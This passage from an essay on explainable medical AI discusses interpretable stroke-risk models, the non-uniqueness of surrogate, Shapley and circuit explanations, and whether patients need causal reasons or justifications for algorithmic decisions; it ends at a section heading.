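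A surrogate can also match nearly every output and still use the wrong factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The surrogates that could not separate high blood pressure from diabetes had the same problem. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

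Her argument that a perfect surrogate would replace the black box works best against global surrogates. A local surrogate could be exactly right for men in their seventies and useless for everyone else, so it would explain those men's predictions without making the black box unnecessary. Similarly, the statement "With normal blood pressure, the model's output would be 6%" is exactly right about the invented patient but too incomplete for a hospital to use in place of the model.

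Rudin's positive proposal depends on interpretable models being accurate enough. The Rashomon effect gives her a reason to expect that they are, because a large and varied set of good models will probably include a simple one. Her example is a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, but predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, regulators could forbid black boxes when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make developers report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

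Breiman drew the opposite lesson. He thought that accuracy generally required complex models, and advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the result. His random forests made fewer errors than single decision trees on each of ten datasets. For breast cancer, the forest's error rate was 2.9% and the tree's was 5.9%, but for diabetes the difference was smaller, at 24.2% against 25.3%.

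Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, offers an explanation that fits these two results. Some outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, two patients with the same age, blood pressure and habits may differ in whether they have a stroke. Noise makes complex models less reliable on new cases, which pushes analysts towards simpler ones, and it also leaves many models with about the same error. Complex networks can do much better on images because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin also points out that Breiman's trees came from a method that picks one question at a time without searching for the best whole tree. Newer methods do search for it, so his comparison probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model today.

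This reasoning suggests that an accurate interpretable model for stroke probably exists, but doesn't guarantee it. Someone still has to find the model and test it.

### A stroke model that fits on a page

Letham and colleagues did so for people with atrial fibrillation. They started from the insurance claims of 11.1 million people on Medicaid, the American programme for people with low incomes, and selected those with a year of records on either side of the diagnosis. Of these 12,586 patients, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke in the following year. This is one of the lists the method produced:

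| Use the first line that fits | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (which indicates an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke" | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without a stroke from it | 15.8% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| 70 or younger | 4.6% |
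| Everyone else | 8.7% |

The method favours short lists with few conditions per line, and Letham and colleagues chose its settings to make the list about as complex as CHADS₂. They also left out rare combinations of conditions, so an uncommon disease could not appear in the list, however strongly it predicted stroke.

They measured accuracy by dividing the patients into five parts and testing on each part a model built from the other four. The average C-statistics were:

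| Model | C-statistic | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a longer version of CHADS₂ | 0.677 | Yes |
| Two standard decision-tree methods | 0.704 each | Yes |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | Yes |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | No |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | Yes |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on its weights | 0.767 | Partly |
| Random forest | 0.774 | No |
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 | No |

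The single list clearly beat CHADS₂ and came close to the random forest. The version that matched the random forest averages many lists, and Letham and colleagues acknowledge that it is no longer interpretable. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes the stroke model as matching the most accurate algorithms while remaining as interpretable as ordinary clinical scores, but no single version did both.

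The gap between the single list and the random forest also differed by sex. In separate models for women and men, the list scored 0.017 below the forest for women and 0.035 below it for men. For men, it scored barely higher than CHADS₂, at 0.738 against 0.730.

### Many readable models

An interpretable model such as a rule list avoids the problem of competing surrogates, because the list shows how a patient's risk was calculated. Suppose the 70-year-old man with atrial fibrillation who scored two on CHADS₂ has none of the conditions in the first five lines of the list. His risk is then 4.6%, because he has none of those conditions and is no older than 70. A doctor who told him only that his age was the reason would leave out half of the explanation, but anyone could check her statement against the list.

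The stroke list is still subject to the Rashomon effect. The same man's CHADS₂ score comes from his high blood pressure and diabetes, neither of which is in the list. Both models are readable, but they base their predictions for him on entirely different factors. They are not equally accurate, so this pair doesn't prove that equally good lists disagree. But Letham and colleagues expect such ties, and say that their list for predicting who survived the Titanic may be "one of many". Their five rounds of testing also produced five stroke lists, which shared many conditions. This suggests that the method is more stable than the trees in Breiman's experiments.

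In one use they suggest for their method, a hospital could make its predictions with the more accurate average and show patients several individual lists as example explanations. This would bring back the original difficulty, because each list would be an incomplete account of a model that nobody can read.

Rudin sees many good models as an advantage because doctors can choose one that makes sense to them. That seems right if the aim is a usable model, but the reason a patient hears then depends partly on which model the hospital chose. "The list puts you at 4.6% because of your age and medical history" is a fact about the list. Another hospital could give the same man a different reason that is equally true of its own model.

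### How much accuracy to give up

Some philosophers object to giving up any accuracy to make a model readable. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports the argument of Alex John London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about why. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so anyone who prefers it should show that its other benefits outweigh that risk.

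Hatherley and colleagues answer that accuracy helps patients only through what people do with the predictions. Doctors may ignore or respond badly to a model they don't understand, so the less accurate model could sometimes lead to better health. This is plausible, but showing that it holds for stroke would require comparing patients' health under the two models.

The size of the loss also matters. If a thousand pairs each contained one patient who had a stroke and one who didn't, the random forest would rank about 774 pairs correctly and the single rule list about 756. That 18-pair difference doesn't correspond to 18 strokes, because many of the patients would get the same treatment either way. Zhou and colleagues found about the same clinical benefit from stroke models whose C-statistics were much further apart. London's objection is weak when the difference is this small, though it would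 be strong if a black box improved many treatment decisions. Cinà and colleagues similarly think the trade-off should be decided case by case.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) defends interpretable models under certain conditions. He considers two purposes, which are ensuring that a model still works in new hospitals and helping doctors decide well when they use it. He distinguishes strong interpretability, which means using simple models such as regressions and small trees, from a moderate version that builds readable parts into a neural network. He doubts that simple models can replace the best networks where those networks perform extremely well, and finds the moderate version more promising.

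Grote's main example is a network that examines mammograms by comparing parts of the image with typical examples it has learned. Its C-statistic was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote says it is unclear how the network compares with an unrestricted one, so nobody can tell how much performance, if any, it loses by being readable. He also admits that the line between built-in and post-hoc explanations is blurred in such hybrids.

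Grote argues that whether readable models are accurate enough is an empirical question, and that a new black box could change the answer for a given task. Even if readable models are less accurate, he would prefer a model that doctors understand and that works consistently in different places to one that usually does very well but can fail badly. Arguing against London, he cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. The example shows why hospitals need to test models locally, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability, since a readable model might have failed on dark images too.

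His doubts about simple models come largely from medical images. They are less convincing for a stroke model with ten routine inputs, where Rudin's case is strongest.

### Predicting a stroke and causing one

An accurate and readable model may still be a poor guide to causes. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with simulated patients, for whom they knew every cause because they had written the rules. They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 patients to predict kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin use. The model had a C-statistic of 0.80, and they explained it with SHAP.

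- Smoking came last in importance. In the simulation, smoking caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, so it added little once the model had the patient's blood pressure.
- Older patients had lower predicted risks, although age increased the risk of disease in the simulation. The data included only people in hospital. Age and kidney disease both made admission more likely, so younger people in hospital were more likely to be there because of their kidneys.
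- Insulin came first, although it had no effect on the disease. Diabetes caused both the disease and the insulin prescriptions, and the model had no record of who had diabetes.

SHAP described all three patterns in the model correctly. A doctor who read them as causes might tell patients that smoking hardly matters, or even take them off insulin. Carriero and colleagues stress that an interpretable model trained on the same records would have the same limits. The stroke list, for example, leaves out high blood pressure, a cause of strokes, possibly because earlier strokes and narrowed arteries already carry much of the same information. It includes an altered state of consciousness, which is more plausibly a sign of illness than a cause of strokes.

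Rudin accepts this limit. She thinks an interpretable model can be valuable even if none of its factors is a cause. Earlier crimes, for example, help predict later ones without causing them.

The importance of a factor can reflect its causal effect, and Fisher and colleagues give three conditions under which it does for a treatment that patients either receive or don't. The model must give the true average outcome for every kind of patient. Among patients with the same recorded facts, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Each kind of patient must also have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. Even then, a model's reliance on the treatment does not equal the size of its effect. If nearly everyone takes a drug, shuffling who took it changes very little, so reliance stays close to 1 however many strokes the drug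 prevents.

Rudin prefers to study causes by matching patients who are almost identical except for one factor and comparing what happens to them. Doctors can look at the matched patients and judge whether the comparison is fair. But analysts can match patients only on recorded factors. In the kidney simulation, matching on smoking, age and blood pressure would still compare insulin users, who mostly have diabetes, with people who mostly don't, and insulin would still look harmful.

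## Which tests can rule explanations out

Questions about the causes of stroke require evidence about patients, but anyone who can run a black box can test an explanation of it. The number of explanations that remain after testing depends on which records the analyst runs through the black box and which explanations she considered at the start.

### From 31 rules to one

The running table already rules out most of the 31 rules for the invented 70-year-old. The black box stops labelling him high-risk if he is under 65, so its rule must include age. It also stops if his blood pressure is normal, so the rule must include blood pressure. Smoking, diabetes and being male could each still be in the rule or not, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

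The analyst then tests three more copies of the man, one who doesn't smoke, one who doesn't have diabetes and one who is female. If the label changes, the factor that was changed is in the rule; otherwise it isn't. Each run halves the number of possible rules, from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. If the label stays high all three times, the rule must be "high risk if the patient is 65 or over and has high blood pressure".

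This works only if the black box really has a rule of this form. The same runs leave more possibilities if the analyst considers other kinds of rule:

| Rules the analyst considers | Fit the man's own label | Also fit the running table | Also fit the three extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only if every factor on a list is present | 31 | 8 | 1 |
| Any rule in which an extra risk factor never changes "high" to "not high" | 7,580 | 19 | 9 |
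| Any rule at all | 2.1 billion | 268 million | 34 million |

One of the nine rules requires age, high blood pressure and at least two of the other three factors. Under that rule, a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure who neither smokes nor has diabetes is not high-risk, but under the simple rule he is. Four more runs would be enough to find the right rule among the nine. If the analyst assumes nothing about the rule, each new run only halves the number of possible rules, so she has to try all 32 combinations of the five factors.

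### When no single change matters

A different invented black box labels patients high-risk if they are 65 or over and have high blood pressure, or if they smoke and have diabetes. The man meets both sets of criteria. If he were under 65, he would still be high-risk as a smoker with diabetes, and if he stopped smoking, he would still be high-risk because of his age and blood pressure. No single change alters his label, so an analyst who tries one change at a time may conclude that none of the factors matters.

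She should conclude that her list of rules was wrong. Under each of the 31 rules, at least one of the five single changes would end the "high" label, so if none of them has an effect, all 31 are ruled out.

To find the two routes, she has to change two factors at once. Changing both factors removes the label for four of the ten pairs, and each of those four has one factor from each route. If she assumes that an extra risk factor never improves the label, she needs only two more runs, one on an older woman whose only other risk factor is high blood pressure and one on a younger woman with normal blood pressure who smokes and has diabetes. That makes 18 runs in all. Without the assumption, she needs all 32.

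Shapley values would show that four of the factors matter. Compared with a reference patient who has none of the factors, age, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes would each get a quarter of the credit. But they would also get a quarter each if the black box required all four at once, so that changing any one of them would remove the label. A doctor who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell whether stopping smoking would change the man's label.

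*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of explaining neural networks, calls this kind of case overdetermination, because several routes are each enough to produce the same result. In underspecification, by contrast, several explanations fit the same observations. The paper suggests allowing fewer kinds of explanation to address underspecification, and testing the system in more varied ways to address overdetermination. Restricting the kinds of rule helped with the first black box but would have excluded the right answer for the second.

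Even with all 32 outputs, an analyst can't identify a single best summary of the second black box among the 31 rules. "65 or over with high blood pressure" and "smoker with diabetes" tie, because each matches 26 of the 32 outputs.

### Too many records to try

Ten inputs with a hundred possible values each allow 100 billion billion different records. A computer that ran the black box a million times a second would need about three million years to try them all.

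Many questions need far fewer runs. To find out how one patient's output changes with his blood pressure, an analyst can try a hundred values and keep the other inputs fixed. Trying every combination of values takes 450,000 runs for all pairs of the ten inputs and 120 million for all sets of three. That would reveal a pattern like the two routes, but not one that appears only when four inputs change together.

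Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, calculated how many runs would guarantee a reliable answer to one such question. In their example, an analyst wants to know whether changing ten inputs, such as pixels where a watermark appears, by up to 5% can move a model's output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. By their formula, one input would need only five runs, and at the same rate 20 inputs would need around 200 million.

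These figures hold if the output can't change faster than the inputs do. Without a limit like this, the output could jump between two tested input values, and no number of runs would rule that out.

Many possible records don't describe any real person, such as one for a 40-year-old who has smoked for 50 years. If two explanations disagree only about such records, a test can show which is right about the black box, but the difference affects no patient. Unrealistic records can also make an explanation misleading, as with the models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME.

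One compromise is to make up records that resemble real ones. Bastani and colleagues estimated the distribution of their patients' characteristics and used it to generate artificial patients. Their method sorts patients into clusters but lets the characteristics vary independently within each cluster, so it can still produce unlikely combinations.

### Fresh patients and repeated runs

A surrogate may match the black box well on the records used to fit it but badly on others. Bastani and colleagues therefore measured fidelity on patients they had set aside, and repeated this for 20 random splits of the data. This test rules out surrogates that fit only their own sample.

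Testing on fresh patients is a weak way to separate two surrogates that both fit well. If they disagree about one patient in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that a sample of a hundred fresh patients will include no one they disagree about. Fresh patients also don't help when two conditions always occur together. An analyst who can choose which records to test should look for those on which the remaining explanations disagree.

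Some people who check explanations can't choose which cases they see. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases, with the black box's output and a local explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold. To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases from its region, so the sample size she needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population that the region covers. If a region covers one patient in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 will typically contain about one patient from it.

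Small regions may be unavoidable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe artificial data in which, for some cases, a straight-line explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover a tiny share of the data, about one case in 20,000 when there are ten inputs. They designed this example to be difficult, and they think auditors can check some rule-based explanations when the data have few inputs, as is usual for stroke models. The limit also applies only to auditors who must use the cases they are given. An auditor who can run the black box could make up as many records in the region as needed.

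Another common check is to repeat the explanation method and see whether the answer changes. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model. With 2,000 made-up patients for each question, two trees shared an average of 52% of their questions, and with 20,000 they shared 67%. They also proved that the trees converge to a single tree as the number of samples grows, provided that two questions never tie for best.

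Running an explanation method repeatedly on the same prediction shows whether its explanations depend on chance, but it can't reveal a mistake the method makes every time, such as always splitting the credit evenly between high blood pressure and diabetes.

### What an attribution leaves open

People who accept Shapley's axioms and use the same reference patients will get the same attribution. This settles which numbers to report, but black boxes with the same attribution can still behave differently, and can even respond in opposite directions to the same change.

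Suppose two models use only systolic blood pressure. Both predict a 20% risk for a patient with a pressure of 160, and both average 12% over the reference patients, so an explanation of either model attributes the 8-percentage-point difference to blood pressure. But if the patient's pressure fell to 155, one model would lower the predicted risk to 18% and the other would raise it to 22%.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each factor, each factor's number depends only on its own function. Suppose a doctor uses the number for blood pressure to decide whether the model's output rises or falls with blood pressure. However she interprets it, the success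 rates she can guarantee for rising and falling models add up to no more than 100%, which she could match by tossing a coin.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The input must vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. The five yes-or-no factors don't qualify.
- The model could be any member of a varied class that includes functions made of straight pieces, as many neural networks are. The theorem doesn't apply if the reader knows that the model is linear.
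- Some reference patients must have values outside the range that the question is about.
- The reader must rely on the attribution alone.

The example of the four quarters shows that yes-or-no factors can cause similar trouble, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

The theorem is about guarantees, so attributions might still work well for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them clinical. They used attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

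A stroke model may be easier to interpret because people often know more about how it behaves. If its developers have made sure that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises, a doctor knows the direction of blood pressure's effect before seeing any attribution. Without such knowledge, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and running the model to answer it.

A fuller attribution can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate numbers for each factor fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated factors, and proposes giving credit to groups. In the running table, the explanation would report the 12 points that age and blood pressure add only in combination, instead of splitting them between the two factors. Readers could then work out all four outputs from the explanation. But ten factors can form 1,023 groups, counting single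 factors, so someone still has to choose which to report.

### Averaging explanations or reporting all of them

Averaging explanations that disagree gives a result that depends on which explanations the analyst included. Suppose we take a majority vote of the 31 rules on what happens if the man stops smoking. Sixteen predict "not high" and 15 predict "high". The split is the same for every other single change, so the majority always agrees with the rule that requires all five factors. That outcome reflects only how many of the listed rules contain each factor, so it provides no evidence about the black box.

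Averaging can also make a correct explanation wrong. For example, when high blood pressure and diabetes always occurred together, the surrogate that credited only blood pressure was exactly right. Averaging it with the surrogate that credited only diabetes would split the credit evenly between the two conditions.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make a stronger case for averaging, but for a different problem. They retrain a model on the same data from different random starting points and compare how SHAP ranks the factors. When two factors are closely correlated, retraining can reverse their order up to half the time. They prove that a ranking that is faithful to each model and stable under retraining can't also be complete, meaning that it orders every pair of factors. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models brings reversals below 1%,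 but factors that are equally important on average come out tied.

A tie fairly summarizes what the training process tends to produce, but the one model that the hospital uses might rely on blood pressure and ignore diabetes.

The analyst could instead report every explanation that fits. Eight rules fit the running table. All eight include age and blood pressure, but only four include smoking. If the black box has a rule of this form, she can be confident that it uses age and blood pressure, but she needs another test to find out whether it uses smoking. Poyiadzi and colleagues applied a similar idea to surrogates for neighbourhoods of different sizes, and Fisher and colleagues applied it to the models in a Rashomon set.

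A set of explanations is especially useful for counterfactuals. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar point out in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that several counterfactuals can show a patient different ways to change a prediction. They also warn that a factor left unchanged in one counterfactual may still matter. With the two-route black box, the man might hear that he would not be high-risk if he were under 65 and did not smoke, which is true but of little use to him. The full list of four pairs includes normal blood pressure and not smoking, which he may be able to achieve.

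Reporting a set of explanations has its own weakness, because the set includes only the kinds that the analyst considered. If she also accepts approximate fits, the set's size depends on how much error she allows. With the two-route black box, none of the 31 rules would pass an exact test, which would at least show her that something was wrong. If she accepted any rule that matched 80% of the outputs, she would report two rules and might never notice the problem.

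### Looking inside the network

An engineer can usually tell apart two programs with identical outputs by reading their code. A neural network's code shows every multiplication and addition, but not what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out, often by finding a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour they want to explain.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such explanations are unique. They trained networks to perform simple logical operations, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it they found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. They also chose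 two possible algorithms, searched the network for places that behaved like their steps, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the size comparison had exactly one interpretation. Keeping only the circuits with the fewest parts didn't leave just one either.

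These explanations may not all conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network may contain several routes that can each produce the same output on their own, like the black box with two routes to a high-risk label. Two circuits could then both be real, and the mistake would be to present either as the only one.

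Later work on language models supports this more moderate reading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a word or part of a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits varied with how common the copied items were, and even between repeated extractions under the same conditions. Yet connections found with common items also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models processed common and rare items differently. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two separate rules, so the tests could have found one here. But the study covered only two narrow tasks, and it could have missed finer differences inside each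 component.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small groups of neurons in language models answering two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, such as which country the tower is in. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France" in this example) above the final one ("Paris"). Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

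Yavuz also found that the result can depend on what replaces a neuron's value. In a test on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them the values they had on other questions made almost no difference. An analyst makes the same choice of replacement values when she picks a reference patient for SHAP.

Even with full access, researchers therefore still need conventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher can match any neural network to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. They even obtained perfect matches for language models with random, untrained weights. Allowing only simple, linear matches prevents this, but nobody knows whether networks always store information linearly. *Tracking Equivalent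 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an interpretation depends on how much detail the researcher wants, so one circuit can have several interpretations.

### Which disagreements more evidence can settle

| Source of disagreement | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations differ on records that nobody has tried | Whether smoking affects the man's label | More queries |
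| Several routes lead to the same label | Age with high blood pressure, or smoking with diabetes | More queries that change several factors at once |
| Factors always occur together in the sample | High blood pressure and diabetes | More queries, on made-up records |
| The explanation method samples at random | Two runs of LIME name different main factors | More queries, unless the factors tie |
| The explanation must be short or cover a chosen neighbourhood | Two one-factor surrogates tie | A convention |
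| Factors act together, or reference patients differ | Age gets 0, 4, 10 or 16 points | A convention |
| Different calculations always give the same outputs | A formula or a stored list | Access to internals |
| One network has several valid descriptions | Many circuits for "exclusive or" | Access to internals and a convention |

Where the table gives only a convention, no test can settle the disagreement, because there is no hidden fact to find. More queries would help with some of the others, but settling them may take more runs than anyone can do. Someone without access to the black box can't settle even the simplest of these disagreements. For example, the man could learn from a single run whether stopping smoking would change his label, but only if somebody is willing to run the model for him.

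## What non-uniqueness means for patients, clinicians and regulators

A patient who hears two explanations of the same prediction may want to use them to lower his risk of a stroke, get a different decision, or check that he was treated fairly. His doctor may only want to know when to ignore the model. Having several explanations matters much more for some of these purposes than for others.

### Lowering the output and lowering the risk

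Suppose one explanation of the invented 70-year-old's result includes his smoking, and another includes only his age and blood pressure. He should stop smoking in either case, because the evidence that smoking causes strokes comes from studies that followed smokers, former smokers and people who never smoked, not from the model. If the model doesn't use smoking as an input, its output will stay at 20% after he quits, even though his real risk has fallen.

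The output and the risk can also come apart in other ways:

| Change | Output of the model | His risk of stroke |
|---|---|---|
| He stops smoking, but the model does not use smoking | No change | Falls |
| A drug lowers his blood pressure | Falls | Falls, perhaps by much less |
| A nurse lets him rest first and gets a lower reading | Falls | No change |
| He stops his insulin, which the model treats as a sign of illness | Falls | Does not fall, and his diabetes gets worse |

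The running table shows how far the model's output could differ from the real effect of a blood-pressure drug. Suppose the man's true risk is 20%, the same as the model's output, and the drug cuts that risk by a quarter, to 15%, which his hospital still counts as high. If the drug also brings his reading down to normal, the model's output falls to 6%, because the model was trained on 70-year-olds with normal readings, many of whom have had normal blood pressure all their lives. A doctor who took that output as a forecast of the drug's effect would tell him to expect a fall of 14 percentage points instead of 5.

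A randomised trial of the drug measures the last column of the table. Even a unique and perfectly accurate explanation of the model would describe only the middle column, so non-uniqueness isn't the main obstacle for a doctor choosing a treatment.

Non-uniqueness becomes a serious obstacle when a decision depends directly on the model's output. Suppose an insurer charges more to anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or higher. A man who is told that smoking was the reason may quit and find that his premium hasn't changed. Babic and Cohen mostly have this kind of case in mind when they argue that post-hoc explanations fail to guide action. In their examples, a rejected student, borrower and prisoner each want a different decision next time.

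One reply is that these people don't need a surrogate, because the insurer could run the model on an altered copy of the man's record. Babic and Cohen accept in a footnote that letting people run a model can bring "limited benefits". That seems to understate the benefits, since a single run would answer the man's question about his premium.

The answer might not last, because developers retrain models on new data. Babic and Cohen point out that even a boundary everyone can see may move before an applicant reapplies. The man may also be unable to change one fact without changing another. People often gain weight when they stop smoking, so the insurer should also run the model for him as a non-smoker who is a few kilograms heavier.

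### Actual reasons and acceptable reasons

Someone who asks for a reason may care more about whether the decision was fair than about what to do next. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what led somebody to act, while a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. If a lender refuses a loan out of racism, racism is the motivating reason, even if the applicant's low income would have been a good normative reason to refuse.

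In 2023, Babic and Cohen demanded that explanations give motivating reasons. Algorithms don't have motives, so Babic and Cohen use the term loosely to mean the inputs that actually produced the model's output.

In *Explanation and justification*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield took a different view in 2021, arguing that most people care little about the mathematics inside a model and want to know whether the decision followed the rules of their community. Scanning a loan officer's brain might show that a certain region was instrumental in refusing a loan. That would be a true cause of the refusal, but neither a good nor a bad reason for it. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification, while a bribe, the applicant's race or the result of a poker game is not.

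Babic and Cohen take Hadfield to mean that a bank may justify a decision with any legitimate reason that fits the data, but she also wants to know that the decision "did not turn on illegitimate factors", which is a question about causes. Non-uniqueness would be harmless if she wanted only a legitimate reason, because a decision can have several good reasons in its favour.

Sixteen of the 31 rules include being male. A doctor may properly take a patient's sex into account, but EU law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums. If an insurer explains the man's high premium with one of the other 15 rules, such as his age and blood pressure, it has given a legitimate reason that fits his result, but it hasn't shown that his sex played no part. To show that, it would have to change his sex in the record and run the model again, and do the same for other customers.

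To show why legitimate reasons aren't enough, Babic and Cohen describe two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap between them had grown too wide. Both are good reasons to slow down. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the second pilot won't expect the leader to slow, and they may crash. The example is persuasive about predicting what someone will do, but it is weaker against Hadfield, who is mainly concerned with whether a decision was proper.

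In another of their examples, a judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, a reason he never uses against white defendants. Each sentence looks acceptable by itself, and the problem shows up only when someone compares many cases. Comparing cases doesn't require access to the judge's mind, which suggests that an auditor could check whether a hospital or an insurer applies its stated reasons to everyone.

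Courts already tolerate some uncertainty about a judge's real motives. US appeals courts generally review the reasons in the written opinion and don't ask what else might have influenced the judge. Babic and Cohen argue against extending this tolerance to algorithms. They say people often can't identify their own motives, so requiring them to would be pointless, but with an interpretable model, people can see which inputs produced the output.

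By 2026, Babic and colleagues, writing with Julian Savulescu, had moved much closer to Hadfield. They still favour interpretable models for critical decisions and think that surrogates fail to provide the actual reasons. But they doubt that simple models can replace the largest ones, or those that read images and text. For such models, they conclude that what matters to people is "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation".

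In one thought experiment, an algorithm ranks 100 patients for kidney transplants. It gives the first 50 places to the white patients, who are in their fifties and in poor health, and the rest to the Black patients, who are in their twenties and in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is in 57th place. He could learn exactly how the algorithm weighed his record and still have good reason to object. He needs the hospital to give a moral argument for the ranking, about need, likely benefit and equal treatment, and it is hard to think of one that would work.

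Babic and colleagues accept that a decision can usually be justified in more than one way, and they want people, not software, to justify it. A hospital should be ready to revise its reasons when it sees their effects. If it treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as white patients, it has to ask whether the white patients are really sicker or its tests are missing illness in Black patients.

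This is a better account of fairness than any list of factor scores could be, but it doesn't replace what the authors asked for in 2023. Even an excellent justification for Tom's place in the queue might not tell him what would move him up.

### Justifying a treatment to the patient

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) applies the idea of justification to treatment. It describes Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live, and hopes to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor would have suggested chemotherapy, but his algorithm recommends palliative care, and he can't tell her why. He knows only that it aims for the most quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of poor health as less than a year of good health.

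The recommendation may or may not suit Alice. The algorithm might have predicted that chemotherapy would make her last months unbearable, or that it wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. It might also have taken no account of the birth. If the doctor just follows the algorithm, he replaces her priorities with its priorities. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that even a correct "trust me, I know what you care about" would not be enough, because Alice is entitled to see for herself how the treatment fits her values.

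They argue that a faithful explanation of the algorithm would often be the wrong kind of information. Suppose another patient, Hal, learns that the algorithm recommended palliative care partly because he plays badminton. In the training data, badminton players happened to do better with palliative care. Hal may reject the advice as absurd, even though it is right for him because he loves food and chemotherapy would give him nausea and mouth sores.

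Muralidharan and colleagues therefore propose a hypothetical system they call Justifiable AI. One model makes the recommendation, and a second, probably a language model, writes one or more arguments for it. The arguments don't have to match the first model's calculation. In Alice's case, the second model might write that chemotherapy would add only six months to her life and cause moderate discomfort. Her doctor checks the medical facts. Alice answers that six months is exactly what she wants and that she can bear the discomfort, so they choose chemotherapy.

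A language model could write a plausible argument for either treatment. The method would then produce many fitting explanations by design, and a patient might accept bad advice because it came with a good argument. Muralidharan and colleagues rely on the doctor and patient to catch this. Alice's case shows how they could, because the argument contained claims that doctor and patient could check without knowing anything about the algorithm. A doctor could check more rigorously by also asking for the best argument against the recommendation.

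The proposal suits a choice of treatment much better than a prediction. Whether Alice should have chemotherapy depends partly on her values, which isn't true of the 70-year-old's chance of a stroke. An argument from his age, smoking, diabetes and blood pressure would support a prediction of 12% or 35% as well as it supports 20%. To justify the 20% figure, the hospital needs evidence that about 20% of such patients go on to have strokes.

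### Do approximate explanations help doctors?

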